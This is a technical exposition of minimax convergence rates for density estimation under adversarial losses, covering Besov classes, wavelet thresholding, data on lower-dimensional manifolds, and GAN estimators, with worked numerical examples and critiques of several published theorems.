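In d dimensions the sum runs over about 2^(dj) locations. With p = 1 only the sum of the absolute values matters, and the ramp and the step both have α = 1. With p = 2 large coefficients count for more, so the step drops to α = 1/2 while the ramp stays at 1. With p = ∞ only the largest coefficient counts, and the step has α = 0. For a given α, the roughness can therefore be concentrated in a few places when p is small, but must be more spread out as p grows.

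Sobolev classes are the case p = 2, and Hölder classes (for non-integer α) are the case p = ∞. Haar wavelets cannot capture smoothness beyond one derivative, so the theory uses smoother wavelets. The full definition has a third index for how the scales are combined, but it seems to change the rates only by logarithmic factors.

The test functions also have an index, q. With q = ∞, smoothness β = 0 gives total variation and β = 1 gives Wasserstein-1, up to details that affect only logarithms. For other values of q, the loss at β = 0 is the L^(q′) distance between densities, where 1/q + 1/q′ = 1. When q is small, test functions can concentrate on a tiny region, so the loss depends more on the places where the estimate is worst.

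### Dense and sparse errors

Suppose the density lives on a bounded region, α ≥ d/p and 1/p + 1/q ≥ 1. Uppal and colleagues proved that the minimax rate is then n^(−r) up to logarithmic factors, where r is the smallest of

- 1/2,
- (α+β)/(2α+d),
- (α+β+d(1−1/p−1/q)) / (2α+d(1−2/p)).

The parametric rate and the Sobolev rate are familiar, and the last exponent is new. It never binds when 1/p + 1/q ≤ 1.

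The lower bound uses two kinds of perturbation that are hard to detect from n samples. One changes all the wavelet coefficients at a single scale by tiny amounts with unknown signs. This is the earlier construction with a bump in every cell, and it gives the Sobolev exponent. Donoho, Johnstone and colleagues (1996) called this case "dense" in *Density Estimation by Wavelet Thresholding*, which studied one-dimensional densities under L^r losses.

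In the "sparse" case we change one coefficient at an unknown location. Because nothing else at that scale uses up the Besov bound, the coefficient can be as large as 2^(−j(α+d/2−d/p)), up to a constant. Sampling noise in each estimated coefficient is about n^(−1/2), and the largest noise over many locations is about √(log n / n), so a spike smaller than that is lost in the crowd. Ignoring the logarithm, the finest spike that can hide has

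2^j = n^(1/(2α+d−2d/p)).

The test function that gives the largest error is the same wavelet, scaled to the largest size its class allows, 2^(−j(β+d/2−d/q)). Multiplying the two sizes gives an error of 2^(−j(α+β+d−d/p−d/q)), which is n raised to minus the new exponent.

When d = 4, p = 2, q = 1.2, α = 2 and β = 0.5, the dense exponent is 2.5/8 ≈ 0.313 and the sparse exponent is 1.167/4 ≈ 0.292, so the sparse case determines the rate. Reaching an error of 0.1 takes roughly 2,700 samples, ignoring constants. At that sample size, the dense construction changes about 50 coefficients and produces an error of 0.085. The sparse construction changes one coefficient at an unknown location among about 2,700 and produces an error of 0.1. With a slightly smoother loss, β = 0.7, the dense case determines the rate.

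The condition α ≥ d/p keeps the spike from growing without limit as it narrows. It is restrictive, since α must be at least 2 here and would have to be at least 50 in a hundred dimensions. The upper bound also needs the density to be bounded, and the proof of boundedness requires α > d/p. The example has α = d/p, but raising α to 2.01 hardly changes the numbers.

Uppal and colleagues write the numerator of the sparse exponent as α+β+d−d/p−d/q in their lower bound and as α+β−d/p+d/q′ in their upper bound. The two are equal, and both proofs arrive at them. A later corollary has −d/q′ in place of −d/q, which must be a misprint. In the example it would give 0.96 instead of 0.292, and the sparse case would never arise. *Nonparametric Density Estimation under IPM Losses*, a poster of the same results by Uppal, Singh and Póczos, has the same misprint in its main theorem but gives the correct exponent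 in a worked case.

### Wavelet thresholding

The estimator that attains these rates goes back to Donoho and colleagues. It works as follows.

1. For each wavelet, average its value over the samples. This gives an estimated coefficient b̂_jk.
2. Keep every coefficient at the coarse scales, up to 2^j = n^(1/(2α+d)). This is the cutoff of the series estimator.
3. At the finer scales, up to 2^j = n^(1/(2α+d−2d/p)), keep b̂_jk only if |b̂_jk| > K√(j/n), for a suitable constant K. Otherwise set it to zero.
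4. Drop all scales beyond that, and add up the wavelets that remain.

The threshold includes the factor √j because there are 2^(dj) locations at scale j, and the largest of that many noise terms is of order √(j/n). If K is large enough, the estimate of a coefficient that is really zero almost never exceeds the threshold.

The step density shows the benefit of thresholding. With n = 100,000, scale 6 has 64 coefficients, and only one of the true coefficients is nonzero, at about 0.031. Dropping all 64 adds the square of that coefficient, 0.00098, to the squared L² error. Keeping all 64 adds 0.00064, almost all of it noise from places where the density is flat. Keeping only the large one adds 0.00001. With K = 2 the threshold is about 0.015, far above the typical noise of 0.003 and well below 0.031, so thresholding will almost always keep the right coefficient.

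The proof of the upper bound considers three cases. If a true coefficient is well above the threshold, the estimator keeps it with an error of about n^(−1/2) from noise, and the Besov bound limits how many such coefficients there can be. If a true coefficient is below the threshold, the estimator usually sets it to zero, so the error is the coefficient's own size, which is small. In the third case, the estimate and the true coefficient are far apart on opposite sides of the threshold, and a large-deviation inequality shows that the resulting error is negligible.

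As described, the recipe needs α and p to set its range of scales. Donoho and colleagues avoided this by thresholding over a much wider range that depends only on n and the smoothness of the wavelets. A single estimator then came within logarithmic factors of the best rate for many values of α and p at once, although their choice of K still depended on the loss and on a bound on the density's norm.

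### What linear estimators lose

A linear estimator is a sum of contributions, one per sample, each depending only on that sample. The empirical distribution, the kernel estimate with a single fixed bandwidth and the truncated series are all linear. Thresholding is not, because whether it keeps a sample's contribution depends on the other samples.

For α ≥ d/p, Uppal and colleagues found that the best linear estimator has as its exponent the smallest of 1/2, (α+β)/(2α+d) and

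(α′+β)/(2α′+d), where α′ = α − d(1/p + 1/q − 1).

This is the Sobolev formula with α′ in place of α. When 1/p + 1/q > 1, α′ is smaller than α, so the linear rate is slower than the Sobolev rate for every β < d/2. Donoho and colleagues explain the substitution in one dimension. A function of smoothness α and index p also has smoothness α′ at index q′, and linear estimators benefit only from this lower smoothness. In the example, linear estimators converge as if the density had smoothness 2/3 instead of 2.

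Linear estimators do worse because they can't treat a coefficient differently when it turns out to be large. A linear estimator's average output is linear in the density, so if the data come from an equal mixture of two densities, the average estimate is midway between the average estimates for each. Suppose a spike sits at one of 2^(dj) locations. To capture it wherever it is, a linear estimator has to keep the coefficients at all the locations, along with their noise. Under the adversarial loss, the combined noise is 2^(dj/q′) times the noise at a single location. Thresholding removes nearly all of the extra noise.

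In the example, q′ = 6, and an error of 0.1 requires detail about 1/7 wide in each direction, or about 2,700 cells. The linear estimator's noise is 2,700^(1/6) ≈ 3.7 times as large, so it needs about 3.7² ≈ 14 times as many samples, or 37,000 instead of 2,700. Its exponent is 0.219 rather than 0.292.

The gap depends strongly on q. The table keeps d = 4, p = 2, α = 2 and β = 0.5, and again lists the number of samples needed for an error of 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

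| q | Best exponent | Best linear exponent | Samples, best | Samples, best linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 0.313 | 0.313 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 2 | 0.313 | 0.313 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 1.5 | 0.313 | 0.275 | 1,600 | 4,300 |
| 1.2 | 0.292 | 0.219 | 2,700 | 37,000 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 100,000,000 | 100,000,000 |

The row q = 1.5 is in the dense regime, so linear estimators can converge more slowly than the minimax rate even where that rate is the ordinary Sobolev one.

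There is no gap between linear and thresholded estimators when 1/p + 1/q ≤ 1. This covers total variation and Wasserstein-1 for every p, since q = ∞ for both, as well as Hölder smooth densities for every q and the pure Sobolev case p = q = 2. The gap also disappears when β ≥ d/2, where both kinds of estimator reach n^(−1/2). Uppal and colleagues suggest that their result may help explain why GANs do well on images, because a GAN fitted to the thresholded estimate can share its fast rate. But under Wasserstein-1, the loss that the best-known GANs of this type approximate, an ordinary kernel estimate has the same exponent.

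The gap between linear estimators and the best estimators closes again at q = 1, because the loss is then so sensitive to the worst location that even the best estimator can use only the lower smoothness α′. The two formulas that Uppal and colleagues give coincide there, although they write that linear estimators are always suboptimal at q = 1. The rates that Donoho and colleagues give for the largest pointwise error also coincide. Uppal and colleagues also write that linear estimators cannot converge unless α+β is at least d(1/p+1/q), but that condition is missing a "−1". In the example, α+β is only 2.5 and d(1/p+1/q) is 5.3, yet their theorem gives linear estimators the rate of 0.219.

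Arkadi Nemirovski and co-authors noticed the gap between linear and optimal methods in regression in 1985, before work on adversarial losses. For functions of bounded total variation in one dimension, a class that includes steps, the mean squared error of the best linear method falls as n^(−1/2), while that of the best method overall falls as n^(−2/3). At these rates, a linear method needs 10,000 observations instead of 1,000 to reach an error of 0.01. Donoho and Johnstone (1998), in *Minimax Estimation via Wavelet Shrinkage*, found the same gap in regression over all Besov classes with p < 2.

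All of this assumes that the data lie in a bounded region. Juditsky and Lambert-Lacroix showed in *On minimax density estimation on R* that linear estimators are inefficient on the whole real line even for Hölder densities, although these estimators achieve the best rate for such densities on a bounded region.

### Logarithmic factors

The upper bound of Uppal and colleagues has a factor √(log n) that their dense lower bound lacks. Such logarithms are better understood for one-dimensional densities under L^r losses. In the sparse regime the logarithm is unavoidable because the estimator must search many locations, and thresholding attains exactly log n / n raised to the sparse exponent. In the dense regime, Delyon and Juditsky showed in 1993 that a slightly lower threshold removes the logarithm, but their threshold depends on α and p.

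Sharper results are also known for evenly smooth densities. For Hölder densities and test functions with 1 < q ≤ 2, *Minimax spectral estimation of weighted Laplace operators* (2025) shows that a linear wavelet estimator attains the rates that the series estimator attains for q = 2, with a logarithmic factor only at β = d/2.

### Contaminated data

Real data often contain outliers. In *Robust Density Estimation under Besov IPMs*, Uppal, Singh and Póczos (2020) used Peter Huber's model, in which each sample comes from an outlier distribution G with probability ε and from P otherwise. If G has a bounded density, the minimax error is the rate without outliers plus ε, and a smoother G doesn't lower it. They also gave a thresholding estimator for this setting that doesn't require knowing α.

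If G is an arbitrary density on a bounded region, outliers can pile up in a small area and imitate a genuine spike. For 1/p + 1/q ≥ 1 this adds a term ε^s, where

s = (α+β+d(1−1/p−1/q)) / (α+d(1−1/p)).

In the running example s is about 0.29, so 1% of outliers can cause an error of about 0.26 rather than 0.01. A single outlier among 2,700 samples can cause an error of 0.1, as much as the sampling noise. Outliers do much less harm under total variation and Wasserstein-1, where even arbitrary ones add only a term of order ε and thresholding is still optimal. The best linear estimators have the same dependence on ε as thresholding, so their disadvantage disappears with enough contamination.

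## What changes when the data lie on a lower-dimensional surface?

With α = 2 and β = 1, halving the error takes about 25 times as much data in ten dimensions and about 3×10^10 times as much in a hundred. For greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, which have 784 coordinates, the factor is about 10^79. If these rates applied to images, no realistic dataset would be large enough to learn from.

Images occupy very little of the space of possible pixel values. For example, if photographs show one object against a plain background and only the object's orientation changes, three angles determine each picture, so the photographs lie on a three-dimensional surface in that space. The surface's intrinsic dimension d is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it once we know roughly where the point is. The surrounding space has D coordinates, here one per pixel. We can estimate d from the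 data, because doubling the radius of a small ball around a sample multiplies the number of other samples inside by about 2^d.

### No density, but still a distance

A surface of dimension d < D has zero volume in D-dimensional space, so a distribution on it has no ordinary density. We can still define a density per unit of surface area, but densities on two different surfaces can't be compared directly because each is defined relative to its own surface. If the surfaces don't overlap, the total variation between the distributions is 1, as in Arjovsky and colleagues' example of parallel line segments.

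Divol (2021) proved in *Measure Estimation on Manifolds* that when the surface is unknown, the minimax risk under total variation stays above a positive constant, however large the sample size n. The same is true of stronger losses such as KL divergence.

Adversarial losses with smooth test functions avoid the problem because the test functions are defined on the whole surrounding space, so they have averages under any distribution there, with or without a density. If we shift a distribution on a surface by a distance δ, the average of a 1-Lipschitz function changes by at most δ, so the shifted distribution stays close to the original under the loss.

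### The minimax rate on an unknown surface

*Minimax Rate of Distribution Estimation on Unknown Submanifold under Adversarial Losses* (Tang and Yang, preprint 2022, published 2023) derives the fastest rate at which any method can learn a distribution on an unknown lower-dimensional surface. The paper assumes that the samples lie exactly on a bounded surface without edges, such as a sphere. The surface has smoothness ρ > 1, meaning that near each point it is the image of a flat d-dimensional patch under a map with ρ derivatives. The density per unit of area has smoothness α, and the test functions are Hölder functions of smoothness β.

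They also require α ≤ ρ − 1. To write the density in local coordinates, we multiply it by a factor for how much the map stretches area. This factor is computed from the map's first derivatives, so it has only ρ − 1 derivatives, and any higher smoothness of the density would depend on the choice of coordinates.

Up to logarithmic factors, the minimax rate is the slowest of

- n^(−1/2),
- n^(−(α+β)/(2α+d)),
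- n^(−ρβ/d).

The ambient dimension D does not appear in any exponent. For α = 2 and β = 1, reaching an error of 0.1 takes about 46,000 samples, ignoring constants, when the data lie on a ten-dimensional surface in a hundred-dimensional space, compared with about 5×10^34 when the density is spread over the whole hundred-dimensional cube.

The first two terms are the rate for a smooth density on a d-dimensional cube. Tang and Yang obtain them as lower bounds by fixing the surface as a known sphere and perturbing only the density. The third term comes from not knowing the surface.

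### Why rough test functions make a misplaced surface costly

On a d-dimensional surface, n points leave gaps of width about n^(−1/d), as they do in a d-dimensional cube. Inside a gap of width h, a surface with ρ derivatives can rise by about h^ρ undetected, so we can't expect to locate the surface more accurately than n^(−ρ/d). Aamari and Levrard showed in 2019 that this is the best possible rate under the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from a point on either surface to the other surface.

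The loss from such an error depends on β. For β below 1, the distance from a point to the true surface, raised to the power β, is an allowed test function up to a constant. It is zero on the true surface and δ^β on a copy shifted by δ, so with β = 0.1, a shift of 0.001 produces a loss of about 0.5. Setting δ = n^(−ρ/d) gives the third term, n^(−ρβ/d). At β = 0 this term doesn't shrink as n grows, which is the same failure seen with total variation.

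To prove that no estimator can do better, Tang and Yang divide part of a sphere into several times as many cells as there are samples. In each cell they either add a bump of width about n^(−1/d) and height about n^(−ρ/d) or leave the surface alone. A single sample in a cell shows whether that cell has a bump, which was not true of bumps in the density. Each sample provides at most one bit of information, so n samples provide at most n bits, but they choose at least e^(4n) different surfaces, and identifying one of them takes nearly 6n bits. By Fano's inequality, any guess of the surface is wrong at least half the time.

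A misplaced surface adds less to the error when β > 1. The errors in different gaps are unrelated, so a test function must change sign from gap to gap to detect them all. A function of smoothness β that changes sign at scale h = n^(−1/d) has slope at most about h^(β−1). Multiplying this slope by the displacement h^ρ gives an error of n^(−(ρ+β−1)/d). Since ρ − 1 is at least α, this is never larger than the density term, so not knowing the surface doesn't slow the rate for Wasserstein-1 or any smoother loss.

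The surface term and the density term are equal when

β = αd / (2αρ + d(ρ−1)).

With d = 10, α = 2 and ρ = 3, this is 20/32 = 0.625. Below that value, the surface term dominates. The table shows the number of samples needed for an error of 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| β | Surface exponent | Density exponent | Samples, known surface | Samples, unknown surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.075 | 0.161 | 1,700,000 | 2×10^13 |
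| 0.5 | 0.150 | 0.179 | 400,000 | 4,600,000 |
| 0.625 | 0.188 | 0.188 | 215,000 | 215,000 |
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.214 | 46,000 | 46,000 |

A smoother surface is easier to locate, so the threshold falls towards zero as ρ grows.

The empirical distribution also benefits from a low intrinsic dimension. Tang and Yang proved that its error on a surface of dimension d is n^(−β/d), up to logarithmic factors, when β is below d/2. The error depends only on the test functions' values on the surface, where they have fewer directions in which to vary than in the full space. But its rate does not improve when the density or the surface is smoother.

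### Tang and Yang's estimator

Smoothing the sample was enough to reach the optimal rate on the cube, but when the data lie on a surface, an ordinary kernel estimate smooths in all D directions and moves mass off the surface. With α = 2 and d = 10, the best smoothing distance for estimating the density is about n^(−1/14). Moving mass that far off the surface is enough to cause a Wasserstein-1 error of about n^(−1/14), while the optimal rate is n^(−3/14). An estimator therefore has to find the surface and then smooth along it.

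It also has to work piece by piece. No single flat map covers a whole sphere without a tear or a repeated point, which is why an atlas has several pages. Tang and Yang cover the region containing the data with M overlapping balls and use a separate set of coordinates, called a chart, in each. To glue the pieces together they use a partition of unity. This is a set of smooth nonnegative weights w_1, …, w_M that add up to 1 at every point, where w_m is zero outside ball m. The average of any test function then splits into local averages:

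E f(X) = Σ_m E[w_m(X) f(X)].

The procedure has three steps.

1. **Find the surface.** Split the sample into two halves. In each ball, use the first half to fit a smooth map Q from the D-dimensional space to d coordinates and a smooth map G back again, so that G(Q(X)) is as close as possible to X in mean square. (An autoencoder does the same with neural networks.)
2. **Estimate the average of every test function.** Use the second half of the sample, and divide each f into a coarse part and a fine part at the scale n^(−1/(2α+d)), up to a logarithm. For the coarse part, average over the reconstructed samples G(Q(X_i)). For the fine part, use a truncated wavelet estimate of the density in the d local coordinates. Then add a correction for the difference between f(X) and f(G(Q(X))).
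3. **Fit a generator.** Choose, from a class of mixtures of local generators, the distribution whose averages are closest to these estimates in the worst case over f.

The correction in the second step is a Taylor expansion. When β is between 1 and 2, it is the gradient of f at X_i times the gap X_i − G(Q(X_i)), weighted by w_m and averaged over the second half of the sample. For larger β, it also includes higher derivatives. Without the correction, the reconstruction error would contribute n^(−ρ/d) to the loss however smooth the test functions were. With d = 10, α = 2 and ρ = 3, that is n^(−0.3), which is slower than the optimal rate of n^(−0.357) at β = 3. Reaching an error of 0.1 would then take about 2,200 samples instead of 630.

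The correction is also the reason the sample has to be split. Without noise, the fitted maps reproduce the first half of the sample exactly, so those points give no information about the error between them.

The third step uses a GAN objective with better estimates in place of the raw sample averages. If the generator class contains the true distribution, then by the triangle inequality the final error is at most twice the error of those estimates. To sample from the result, one picks a ball at random according to the fitted mixing weights, pushes noise through its generator, and keeps the point x with probability w_m(x), trying again if it is rejected.

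This version requires α and ρ to be known. Tang and Yang also give an adaptive version that chooses both from fine grids and loses at most logarithmic factors in the rate. For ρ, it takes the largest value at which the fitted maps still reproduce the first half of the sample with zero error. For α, it uses Lepski's method, which takes the largest value whose estimates agree with those from every smaller value, to within the error expected at the smaller value. The test for ρ relies on exact reconstruction, so as described it would fail if the data contained any noise.

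### Wasserstein distances

Divol had already obtained the rate for every Wasserstein-p distance with p finite, extending what Niles-Weed and Berthet had proved on the cube. If the density is bounded above and away from zero and α ≤ ρ − 1, the rate for d ≥ 3 is

n^(−(α+1)/(2α+d)),

up to logarithms in the lower dimensions. This holds whether or not the surface is known. It agrees with Tang and Yang's rate at β = 1, where the surface term never governs.

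If the surface is known, Divol's estimator is a kernel density estimate on that surface. Its bias and noise balance at the same bandwidth as on the cube, n^(−1/(2α+d)).

When the surface is unknown, Divol first estimates its area measure, which gives the amount of surface in any region. The method picks a well-spread subset of the samples and fits a d-dimensional plane around each point, with polynomial terms for the curvature. A partition of unity combines these patches. The estimated area measure, scaled to total mass 1, is within about (log n/n)^(ρ/d) of the truth in Wasserstein distance, and no method can improve on n^(−ρ/d). Divol then builds the kernel estimate on the patches instead of the true surface, which does not worsen the rate.

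### The obstacles to using these estimators

The constants may still depend on D. Divol's do not, but Tang and Yang's bound is proportional to the number M of balls, and covering a D-dimensional ball with balls of half its radius takes at least 2^D of them. The bound therefore allows a constant that grows exponentially with D, though it is probably pessimistic because balls that miss the surface contribute no error.

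In *Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks Are Minimax Optimal Distribution Estimators* (2023), Stéphanovitch, Aamari and Levrard call Tang and Yang's estimator purely theoretical, and Tang and Yang agree that its main purpose is to prove the upper bound. The estimator would have to estimate the average of every smooth function on the surrounding space. Stéphanovitch and colleagues also write that the local polynomials in Divol's estimator require too much computation in high dimension. They prove that a GAN can attain the rate on surfaces that are smooth deformations of a torus.

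The objection to Divol's estimator seems to overstate the problem with the ambient dimension D. Divol shows that gradient descent finds each polynomial patch quickly from a simple starting point, and the computation per step grows only linearly with D. The intrinsic dimension d is a bigger problem because the patches have radius about (log n/n)^(1/d). For a million samples and d = 10, the radius is about 0.33 on a surface of size 1, so the patches are hardly local. Divol leaves the estimator's behaviour in practice to future work.

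Stéphanovitch (2024), in *Integral Probability Metrics on submanifolds*, found an estimator that is much simpler to describe. Among all distributions with a density of smoothness α on a closed surface of smoothness α + 1, choose the one closest to the raw empirical distribution under the loss with β = d/2. Under that loss the empirical distribution is already within n^(−1/2) of the truth, up to logarithms, and therefore so is the chosen distribution. Two smooth densities on smooth surfaces can't differ only in fine detail, so closeness under a weak loss implies some closeness under a stronger one. For β between 1 and d/2, the error is at most

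(n^(−1/2))^((α+β)/(α+d/2)) = n^(−(α+β)/(2α+d)),

again up to logarithms. One estimator is thus optimal for every β ≥ 1 at once, with no need to estimate the surface or smooth the data separately. The minimisation still runs over all smooth surfaces, however, and nobody has an algorithm for that.

All three estimators assume a closed surface, meaning it is bounded and has no edge. An object's orientation satisfies this because a full turn brings it back to the start, but brightness doesn't because it has a minimum and a maximum. Tang and Yang's theorem also covers surfaces with edges if the density fades smoothly to zero there, but not if it stops abruptly.

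### Noisy data

Noise is a more serious difficulty. Tang and Yang cite a 2012 result by Genovese and co-authors for data with Gaussian noise of fixed size in all D directions. In that setting, no method can estimate the surface in Hausdorff distance at a rate faster than 1/log n. At that rate, halving the error requires squaring the sample size, for example from a million samples to a trillion.

Tang and Yang prove that noise does not change their rate if it never exceeds n^(−1/2−ρ/d). With ρ = 3, d = 10 and 46,000 samples, that limit is about 0.0002. Rounding a pixel to one of 256 levels on a scale from 0 to 1 can cause an error of 0.002, about ten times the limit.

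That condition is probably much stricter than necessary, at least for Wasserstein distances. Divol shows that noise of size σ perpendicular to the surface adds only a term of order σ to the error, for σ up to about (log n/n)^(2/d). In the same example, this limit on σ is about 0.19, ignoring constants, so noise as large as the target error of 0.1 would not change the order of the error.

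## Do GANs reach the rate if the training data are smoothed first?

A GAN's objective compares the generator with the raw training points, so it does not use any smoothness in P. One remedy is to first compute a smoothed estimate P̃ that uses this smoothness, such as the truncated series, and train the generator to match P̃ instead of the empirical distribution P_n. In theory, a GAN trained this way reaches the minimax rate, and the core of the proof takes three lines. Difficulties arise when neural networks replace the ideal generator and discriminator, and two published theorems need repairs at that step.

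### The oracle inequality

Let G be the set of distributions that the generator can produce, and let Q̂ be the member of G that minimises d_F(Q, P̃). For any Q in G,

d_F(Q̂, P) ≤ d_F(Q̂, P̃) + d_F(P̃, P)

≤ d_F(Q, P̃) + d_F(P̃, P)

≤ d_F(Q, P) + 2 d_F(P̃, P).

The first and last steps use the triangle inequality, and the middle step holds because Q̂ is the minimiser. Choosing the best Q gives

d_F(Q̂, P) ≤ min over Q in G of d_F(Q, P) + 2 d_F(P̃, P).

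Liang proved this in the 2017 draft. Statisticians call such a bound an oracle inequality because the first term is the error of an imaginary oracle who knows P and picks the best generator in G. The second term is the extra error from working with a sample.

The inequality holds for every sample, every stand-in P̃ and every class G. If training leaves the generator's loss τ above the minimum, the bound rises by τ. When training uses only m generated samples, a later version by Liang adds to the bound the sampling error of m outputs from the best generator, plus the largest such error over all generators in G. Both terms shrink as m grows, and generating more samples takes only computing time.

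### Raw or smoothed data

Liang applies the inequality to two substitutes for the true distribution. With the empirical distribution, if the test functions are Hölder, the second term is of order n^(−β/d) for β below d/2. With the series estimate, the second term is the minimax rate n^(−(α+β)/(2α+d)).

If G contains P_n, a GAN trained on raw data returns P_n, and its error is of order n^(−β/d). For a smaller G, this rate is only an upper bound, and the GAN may do better. So Liang's theorem shows that smoothing is sufficient, but not that it is necessary.

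A truncated series can take negative values, in which case we can't draw training samples from it. This doesn't affect the proof, and GAN training needs only the average of each test function under P̃. For the series estimate this average is

E_P̃ f = (1/n) Σ f_ζ(X_i),

where f_ζ is f without its frequencies above the cutoff ζ. In other words, averaging a test function over smoothed data is the same as averaging a smoothed test function over raw data.

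### Instance noise

A kernel estimate is a more practical stand-in because it can be sampled easily, by picking a training point at random and adding noise whose density is the kernel. When the kernel is Gaussian, Liang identifies this with instance noise, a trick for stabilising GAN training that adds fresh Gaussian noise to the images in every batch.

Instance noise is not exactly the same as smoothing the training data, because the noise is usually added to the generated samples as well as the real ones. Adding noise to both only blurs the test functions, so a generator that copies the training points still has zero loss, but not if noise is added only to the data.

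Gaussian noise also can't exploit much smoothness. Adding noise of standard deviation h to every coordinate (and wrapping around at the faces of the cube) multiplies the coefficient of wave z, on average, by

exp(−2π²h²|z|²).

At frequency 1, the added noise shrinks the coefficient by a fraction of about 20h², however smooth the density is. At frequencies near 1/h, it removes most of the coefficient, which can contribute as much as about h^(α+β) to the adversarial loss, as dropping those frequencies did for the series. The bias is therefore of order h² or h^(α+β), whichever is larger. The sampling noise is of order (h^(2β−d)/n)^(1/2) for β below d/2, as it was for the series with ζ = 1/h.

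If α + β is at most 2, the balance between the two comes out as before and the stand-in attains the minimax rate. Above 2, the h² term takes over and the best possible error is

n^(−2/(d+4−2β)),

which no longer depends on α. Under the L² loss, Gaussian noise therefore benefits from at most two derivatives of the density. Under Wasserstein-1 it benefits from only one. The table gives the number of samples needed for an error of 0.1 when d = 10 and β = 1, ignoring constants.

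| α | Best rate | Gaussian noise | Raw data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000,000 |
| 2 | 46,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000,000 |
| 5 | 2,200 | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000,000 |

The constants matter here because at a million samples the formula sets h to about 0.3 of the cube's width, and noise that large reduces the amplitude of even the lowest-frequency wave by 86%.

Changing the shape of the noise doesn't remove the h² term, because that term comes from the noise's variance, and any real noise has positive variance. A kernel with zero variance has to be negative somewhere, so we can't sample from it, but we can compute averages under it by combining two noise levels. We take twice the discriminator's average over data with noise h and subtract its average over data with noise √2·h. This multiplies the coefficient of wave z by 1 − (1 − e^(−a))², where a = 2π²h²|z|²,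 so the bias at low frequencies falls from order h² to order h⁴. The method exploits a combined smoothness α + β of up to 4, which is enough to bring the middle row of the table back to 46,000.

### When both players are networks

So far the discriminator has had access to the whole class F. In practice it computes some other class D. Suppose that every f in F is within δ of some function in D at every point, and that Q̂ now minimises d_D(Q, P̃). Replacing f with its approximation changes each of the two averages by at most δ, so if P̃ is a distribution, the same steps give

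d_F(Q̂, P) ≤ min over Q in G of d_D(Q, P) + 2δ + d_D(P̃, P) + d_F(P̃, P).

This is also in Liang's draft. Because of the third term, D can be too rich. If D contains functions much rougher than those in F, the stand-in's error under d_D may be large even when its error under d_F is small.

Singh and colleagues used an inequality of this kind to state a rate for GANs built from ReLU networks, which are made of linear maps and the function max(x, 0). For any target accuracy ε, their theorem gives the following sizes, up to constants.

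| Network | Layers | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminator | log(1/ε) | ε^(−d/β) log(1/ε) |
| Generator | log(1/ε) | ε^(−d/α) log(1/ε) |

The GAN's worst-case error is then at most a constant times ε plus the larger of n^(−(α+β)/(2α+d)) and n^(−1/2). With d = 10, α = 2, β = 1 and ε = 0.1, the generator has about 100,000 parameters and the discriminator about ten billion, ignoring constants and logarithms. The discriminator is so large because Lipschitz functions in ten dimensions are hard to approximate.

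As printed, the theorem is about a GAN fitted to the raw empirical distribution P_n, but its proof uses a bound for the series estimate. With P_n, the oracle inequality gives only the rate n^(−β/d), so the proof doesn't establish the theorem.

On its most natural reading, the theorem is false. Take d = 10, α = 2 and β = 1, and set ε to the minimax error n^(−3/14). The generator then has about n^(15/14) parameters, which for large n is enough to put a narrow spike of density at every training point. If all weight settings are allowed, the fitted distribution comes within about n^(−3/14) of P_n. But when P is uniform, the distance from P_n to P is of order n^(−1/10), which is much larger, so the GAN's error is also of order n^(−1/10).

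The simplest repair is to replace P_n with the series estimate, as Liang's 2017 version of the theorem does. (The test functions should also be Hölder, because a Sobolev class with β at most d/2 contains unbounded functions, which no network approximates at every point.)

The theorem can also be repaired without smoothing the data, because it claims only that some architecture reaches the rate. Suppose the discriminator computes only smoothed test functions f_ζ. These have the same average over the raw data as over the series estimate, so the GAN's loss is the same for both. If every density in G also has smoothness α, the frequencies above ζ, which this discriminator ignores, add at most a constant times ζ^(−(α+β)) to the error, so the GAN reaches the minimax rate. But the theorem doesn't mention these restrictions on the two networks.

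If the absolute values of the weights entering each unit add up to at most V, which is easy to enforce, a ReLU discriminator with ℓ layers has slope at most V^ℓ. Its functions then belong to a multiple of the Lipschitz class, so smoothing helps under the loss that the network defines. Liang worked this out in 2017, and with the corrected rate the error of the smoothed data is of order V^ℓ·n^(−(α+1)/(2α+d)). The bound that Liang quotes for raw data shrinks as n^(−1/(2ℓ)). For d = 10 and α = 2, the smoothed-data bound has the better exponent with three or more layers, but the raw-data bound is better with two.

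### Density networks and samplers

The proofs of these theorems need G to approximate every smooth density, so they use a generator network that takes a point x and returns a density value at x. Liang acknowledges that this network assigns a score to uniformly drawn points, whereas a generator in practice transforms noise into samples. Liang regards the transformation as computationally better, but considers the score an acceptable way to learn a distribution in theory.

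For Wasserstein-1 we can close this gap. Suppose a map g turns noise into samples from exactly P, and a network stays within δ of g at every point. If we feed both the same noise, their outputs are at most δ apart, so the network's distribution is within δ of P in Wasserstein-1. We then need a g smooth enough for a network of reasonable size to approximate.

Liang cites a theorem of Luis Caffarelli on optimal transport, the problem of turning one distribution into another while moving mass as little as possible. If both densities have Hölder smoothness α, are bounded away from zero, and are supported on convex regions with smooth boundaries, the optimal map has α + 1 derivatives. By the same network-size bounds as before, each coordinate of the map needs about δ^(−d/(α+1)) parameters. With d = 10, α = 2 and δ = 0.1, that is about 2,200 per coordinate, or 22,000 in total, which is fewer than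 the density network needs.

The argument doesn't extend to total variation, because a small displacement can change that distance as much as a large one. Caffarelli's theorem, as stated, doesn't apply to the unit cube because the cube has corners.

### Unevenly smooth densities

For Besov classes, the natural way to smooth the data is with a wavelet-thresholded estimate. Uppal and colleagues proved that a GAN fitted to this estimate has error at most a constant times ε plus the error of the estimate, provided that α > d/p and β > d/q. The depth of the networks grows like log(1/ε), and the other measures of size like powers of 1/ε. Since the thresholded estimate attains the minimax rate up to logarithmic factors, so does the GAN. Uppal and colleagues conclude that GANs can strictly outperform the best linear estimator.

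The condition β > d/q removes most of that advantage. When q = 2, as for the Sobolev losses, β must exceed d/2, and in that range the raw data already attain the rate n^(−1/2). The condition is even stricter for q below 2. When q = ∞, as for Wasserstein-1, linear estimators have the same rate exponent as thresholding for every p.

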